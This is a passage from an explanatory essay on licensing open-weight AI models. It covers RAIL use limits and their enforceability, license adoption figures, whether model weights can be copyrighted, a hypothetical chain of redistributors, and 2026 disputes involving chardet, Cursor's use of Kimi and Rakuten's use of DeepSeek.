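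The point about training inputs is correct, but permissive licenses don't require distributors to supply source either, and the foundation accepts those licenses as free. RAIL differs from them by banning certain uses. The foundation's alternatives would give users more control over their own computing but would not stop someone from using a free model to harass people.

### Who could sue, and over what

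The lawyer Kyle Mitchell is more sympathetic to use limits than Stallman but finds OpenRAIL-M poorly equipped to enforce them. Mitchell's *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* points out that the license requires people who pass on a model to make the limits enforceable but doesn't specify who can enforce them. Suppose Ana releases a model under the license, Ben distributes his own version, and Cho uses Ben's version to harass someone. The license doesn't make clear whether Ana or the victim can sue Cho, or whether Ben has to. It is also unclear whether Ana can sue Ben if he does nothing.

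Ben must also "require" his users to comply. Mitchell would have preferred the license to make users "agree to" comply, which lawyers readily recognize as contract language. It is also unclear whether requiring compliance means warning violators, suing them or only including the right clause.

The RAIL Initiative's guidance leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion. That makes the license easier for developers to adopt, but a victim of harassment may have to rely on a company with little reason to spend money on a lawsuit. A stronger license could require developers who pass on a model to enforce the terms they set for their own users and report suspected violations to the original licensor. It could also let people harmed by a banned use sue.

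Some of the banned uses are also vague, and people could disagree about what counts as disparaging others. Another lawyer, Kate Downing, has argued that this vagueness would probably make some of the RAIL limits unenforceable. Mitchell, in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replies that American contract law has no rule that makes vague terms unenforceable. Courts strike down vague criminal laws because those laws bind people who never agreed to them. When a contract is unclear, courts usually interpret it using dictionaries and evidence about its context.

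In rare cases, a contract is so indefinite that a court decides the parties never made a deal. A user who won that argument could end up worse off, because the entire license would fail, including the permission to use the work. Mitchell also looks at how companies behave. The programmer Douglas Crockford released software on the condition that people use it for "good, not evil", and by his account IBM kept asking for waivers. Vague limits therefore affect cautious companies, including ones whose plans are harmless, while a less cautious user may gamble that nobody will sue.

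### How many models keep the limits

Use limits spread quickly in the early years of open-weight models. McDuff and colleagues found that behavioral-use licenses went from covering almost none of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to covering over 20 percent in the 18 months from mid-2022. In January 2024, they counted about 41,700 repositories under RAIL licenses, compared with 66,400 under Apache, 30,600 under MIT and only about 3,000 under the GPL. The 2025 paper on tracking adherence extended the analysis to 1.7 million models and found that adoption was still increasing. Llama, Google's Gemma and many DeepSeek models have carried use limits.

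These figures count repositories, including those whose developers didn't choose the license themselves. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, released it under an OpenRAIL license, and everyone who publishes a fine-tuned version has to pass on the license's limits on use. One developer's decision can therefore produce thousands of entries. The figures also count a model that nobody downloads the same as one that millions use.

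Downstream projects often drop the limits on use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced licenses from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to software projects that use the models. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to a software project, the project used a permissive license that left out the model's restrictive clauses.

A changed license label doesn't prove a violation, because OpenRAIL-M lets Ben put his own license on his version if the use limits are still somewhere in his terms. He might also have separate permission from Ana. Neither a missing label nor a correct one shows whether users obey the limits.

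Labels still matter because most people learn a model's terms from them. If Ben marks his version of Ana's model as Apache 2.0 and leaves out her limits, he breaks his duty to pass them on. Cho may then build a medical chatbot in good faith, without having agreed not to.

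## Whether model weights can be licensed the way code is

Cho built her medical chatbot without agreeing to Ana's limits. Ana may still be able to stop her if copyright protects the weights, because copyright binds anyone who copies a work. If the weights aren't protected, Ana has a contract with Ben and probably no claim against Cho.

### The case against copyright in weights

Copyright protects human expression, and Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights probably contain too little of it to qualify. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have exercised "creative control" over a work. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and it has refused to register images on that ground. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. A developer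 picks the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of values in the model.

Henderson and Lemley add that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, however they are recorded. Weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. If Henderson and Lemley are right, a developer's license gives a user a permission the user never needed, and the developer has no permission to revoke when the user breaks the license's terms.

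Compiled programs, like model weights, are long strings of numbers that people can't read, and copyright protects them. An American appeals court held this in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. But a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, so the compiled program still contains the programmer's expression. Training doesn't translate the developer's code into weights. That code is a procedure for finding the weights, and it produces different weights from different data.

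Developers can also point to the judgment that goes into the data. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes an unusually hands-on case, in which a small team built a Tamil language model, checked its data filters by reading the text they removed, and rebuilt the fine-tuning data around failures that showed up in a public trial. The team might have a copyright in the dataset as a creative selection, but nobody on the team chose any of the model's 2.53 billion weights. If training had started from different random numbers, the same human choices would have produced different weights.

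Lack of human authorship seems a bigger obstacle to copyright in model weights than their functional nature. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* takes the opposite view, and allows that high-level control of training could be enough for authorship. Programs are functional too, and copyright protects a programmer's choices wherever the function leaves several options open. A model's function leaves many open, since quite different sets of weights can perform equally well. But chance and the training algorithm settle those options, so there are no human choices in the numbers to protect.

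Ana might try a less direct claim by training the model to memorize a poem she wrote, then arguing that everyone who copies the weights copies the poem. Henderson and Lemley doubt that an AI company would try this, because authors are making the same argument in their lawsuits against AI companies. Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs the model, but users can usually run the weights with other software.

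### Database rights, trade secrets and patents

European Union law has a right, separate from copyright, that protects substantial investment in a database, whether or not the database is creative. It lasts 15 years and binds people who never agreed to a contract, so it could support a license for weights in much the way copyright supports the GPL. The Wolters Kluwer article argues that the right could cover weights. The EU's Court of Justice has read "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map.

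The investment test is harder to meet. The court counts money spent on collecting existing material but not money spent on creating new material, and training appears to create the weights. The article argues that the weights represent information that was already in the data. That is a stretch, because nobody could find those values in the data before training. Even if a court accepted the argument, only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so a developer in California could not use it to enforce a license.

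Trade secret law protects weights that a company keeps on its own servers, but Ana gave up secrecy when she posted hers online. A patent would bind everyone who used the invention, even without a contract. But patents cover inventions, such as a faster way of running models, not a particular set of numbers, so Ana would need to have patented something that people can't avoid using when they run her model.

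### What a contract can do on its own

If none of these rights applies, the license is only a contract, and Ana first has to show that someone accepted it. American courts generally enforce terms that a user clicks to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official repository, but other users often upload copies of models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing.

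Federal copyright law may also preempt, or override, the contract. Copyright law leaves some material free for anyone to use, and terms of use that restrict that material may conflict with it. Courts disagree about how far this principle goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so courts can enforce it. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in 2022, when it rejected the lyrics website Genius's claim that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court treated its contract claim as an attempt to control copying. In 2024, Judge Alsup ruled that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts, which X did not own either.

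Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to hold up in court, because they resemble copyright's control over copying and adaptation. A ban on impersonating people is more likely to hold up, since its purpose is to protect privacy and reputation. By that reasoning, a share-alike promise is probably more vulnerable than a limit on use, because it governs how people may distribute modified copies, which copyright already regulates.

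Contract remedies are also weaker than copyright remedies. In the United States, a copyright owner who registered in time can claim damages without proving a loss. In a contract case, Ana would usually have to prove what the breach cost her, which would be hard because she gave the model away. American anti-hacking law is unlikely to help, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer system do not break that law merely by misusing what they find there.

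### One model, five firms

Suppose Ana's license bans using her model for medical advice and requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same ban on recipients. Ben clicks "accept", fine-tunes the model and uploads his version labeled as MIT-licensed, without the ban. Cho downloads it. Dina gets a copy from Cho and sells access to it online. Emil, one of Dina's customers, trains a new model on its answers. Ben, Cho, Dina and Emil all use their models to give medical advice.

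| | If copyright protects the weights | If Ana has only a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, who clicked "accept" | Bound by copyright and by his promise | Bound by his promise, if a court enforces it |
| Cho, who downloaded the version labeled MIT | Bound, because Ben could not give her a permission he didn't have | Not bound |
| Dina, who sells access | Bound, because she copies the weights onto her servers | Not bound |
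| Emil, who trained on the answers | Not bound to Ana | Not bound to Ana |

In the copyright version, Cho's honest mistake does not excuse her, though it may reduce what she has to pay. If Ana's license is open to everyone, Cho can still get permission directly from Ana by accepting the ban. Ana's case is strongest if the ban is a condition of the license and not just a promise. She would probably also have to show that giving medical advice involved copying the weights. It does in the sense that a computer loads them into memory to run the model.

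In the contract version, if Ben had made Cho click "accept" too, she would have owed the promise at least to him. Because he dropped the terms, everyone after him is free of them, and an audit of model licenses suggests that such breaks are common. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* advises companies to investigate the licensing history of any model they get through an intermediary. Cho would be wise to do so as long as courts might recognize copyright in weights.

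The license does not bind Emil in either version because he never copied Ana's weights, and Ana probably has no copyright in the model's answers. OpenRAIL-M defines a model trained on another model's outputs as a derivative, but a definition in a license cannot extend copyright. Such a clause could bind Emil only if he agreed to it, for example in Dina's terms of service, and Dina had no duty to include it. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant asks whether such a clause has any effect in copyright law. Another replies that there is no global consensus, and argues that applying copyleft to models trained on outputs would not automatically violate the initiative's definition of open source, so a license with this clause might qualify as open source even if it does not bind Emil.

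### The same chain with share-alike terms

Now suppose Ana permits medical advice but requires everyone to share their improvements, even if they offer the improved model only online. If copyright protects the weights, Ben violates her license by labeling his version MIT, and Cho and Dina may use it only on Ana's terms. If Dina improves the model, she must offer her customers the new weights. Emil still has no obligations to Ana.

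If copyright doesn't cover the weights, only Ben has broken a promise, because Cho and Dina never made one. Dina can keep her improved version on her servers, where trade secret law protects it. But Ben can't stop anyone who has a copy of the version he published from using it, changing it or passing it on. The weights are also already in a form that people can fine-tune, unlike an executable program released without its source code.

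Without copyright, Ana therefore loses less with a share-alike license than with a use limit. If share-alike fails, her model stays open to everyone and she loses only the power to make Dina publish her improvements, whereas a failed use limit lets people do what Ana wanted to prevent.

### Rewriting copyleft code

Emil's way around the license has a counterpart in ordinary software, where copyright is not in doubt. Chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, was under the LGPL, the GNU Project's weaker copyleft license for libraries. In March 2026 its longtime maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a new version under the MIT license after rewriting the library in about five working days with help from an AI coding agent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that a comparison tool found less than 1.3 percent structural overlap between the new version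 and earlier ones.

Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original library, objected that Blanchard had worked on the old code for too long to claim the rewrite was independent. The low overlap is good evidence against literal copying, but a program can also infringe by borrowing another program's design in enough detail. Nobody had sued over the rewrite when Hatta wrote.

Hatta argues that copyleft always relied on rewriting being expensive. A company that wanted the features of a GPL program could have written its own, but obeying the license was usually cheaper. AI agents are making rewriting the cheaper option, starting with small libraries, and Hatta expects only the largest systems to keep the old protection. The GPL can't prevent this, because it covers only acts that need copyright permission. The limits of copyright may also weaken Blanchard's own MIT license, since there may be little human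 authorship for it to cover if the agent wrote most of the new code.

### Cursor, Rakuten and the missing lawsuits

Two disputes in March 2026 concerned companies that had built on Chinese open-weight models. The coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning where it came from. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer intercepted the app's traffic and found the name of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Users pointed out that Kimi's modified MIT license requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

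Cursor confirmed the origin. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model had gone into the base. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model through a hosting company under an "authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot did not mention the display rule in the statement, so outsiders can't tell whether the partnership waived it. Cursor also built its next model on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

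The other dispute involved the Japanese company Rakuten, which released a model with 671 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 and credited "the best from the open-source community" in describing it. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that developers found DeepSeek V3 named in the model's configuration file and that critics accused Rakuten of "license laundering" for removing DeepSeek's MIT license. The file shows that the models share a design, but not which version of V3 Rakuten started from. The version matters because the original V3 weights came under DeepSeek's own license (DeepSeek, 2023), which limited how they could be used. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that DeepSeek switched to the MIT license with an update in March 2025.

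If Rakuten used the later version, it only had to keep a notice. Even that duty depends on copyright, unless DeepSeek could show that Rakuten agreed to a contract.

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its model terms, although some had suspended accounts. Developers had good opportunities to sue, since people had used open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the license for Stable Diffusion forbids. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but the models' developers did not. AI companies have a reason not to sue, because many of them collected training data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. A company that sued over its own terms could strengthen the case against its data collection.

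IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers further accusations that both companies trained new models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A contract claim would depend on the terms the account holders accepted, and Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are among the terms courts are least likely to uphold.

They would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. California's AI Transparency Act partly does this by requiring AI developers to build hidden labels into generated content and to make licensees keep the labeling function. A developer who learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from a statute, so it does not depend on anyone owning the weights, though Cho could argue that she was never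 a licensee.

### Granting whatever rights exist

A developer who wants few restrictions can avoid the question of ownership. The Linux Foundation designed OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights, to cover everything in a model release. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that version 1.1, from May 2026, grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. Recipients can therefore use the weights whether or not any of these rights apply to them. Those who redistribute the model must include the license and the original notices. According to a lawyer's summary on LexBlog, an earlier draft placed no obligations on outputs.

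Ana could not write use limits or share-alike terms in this way, because a condition binds Cho only if she needs Ana's permission.

OpenMDW 1.1 contains one penalty, which is that people lose their rights if they file or join a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. A programmer who sued over the use of their code as training data would therefore lose permission to use the model, though this matters only if using it requires permission. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that some people may think the clause goes too far, and that he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0. Nvidia, which used to write its own terms for its models, has adopted OpenMDW.
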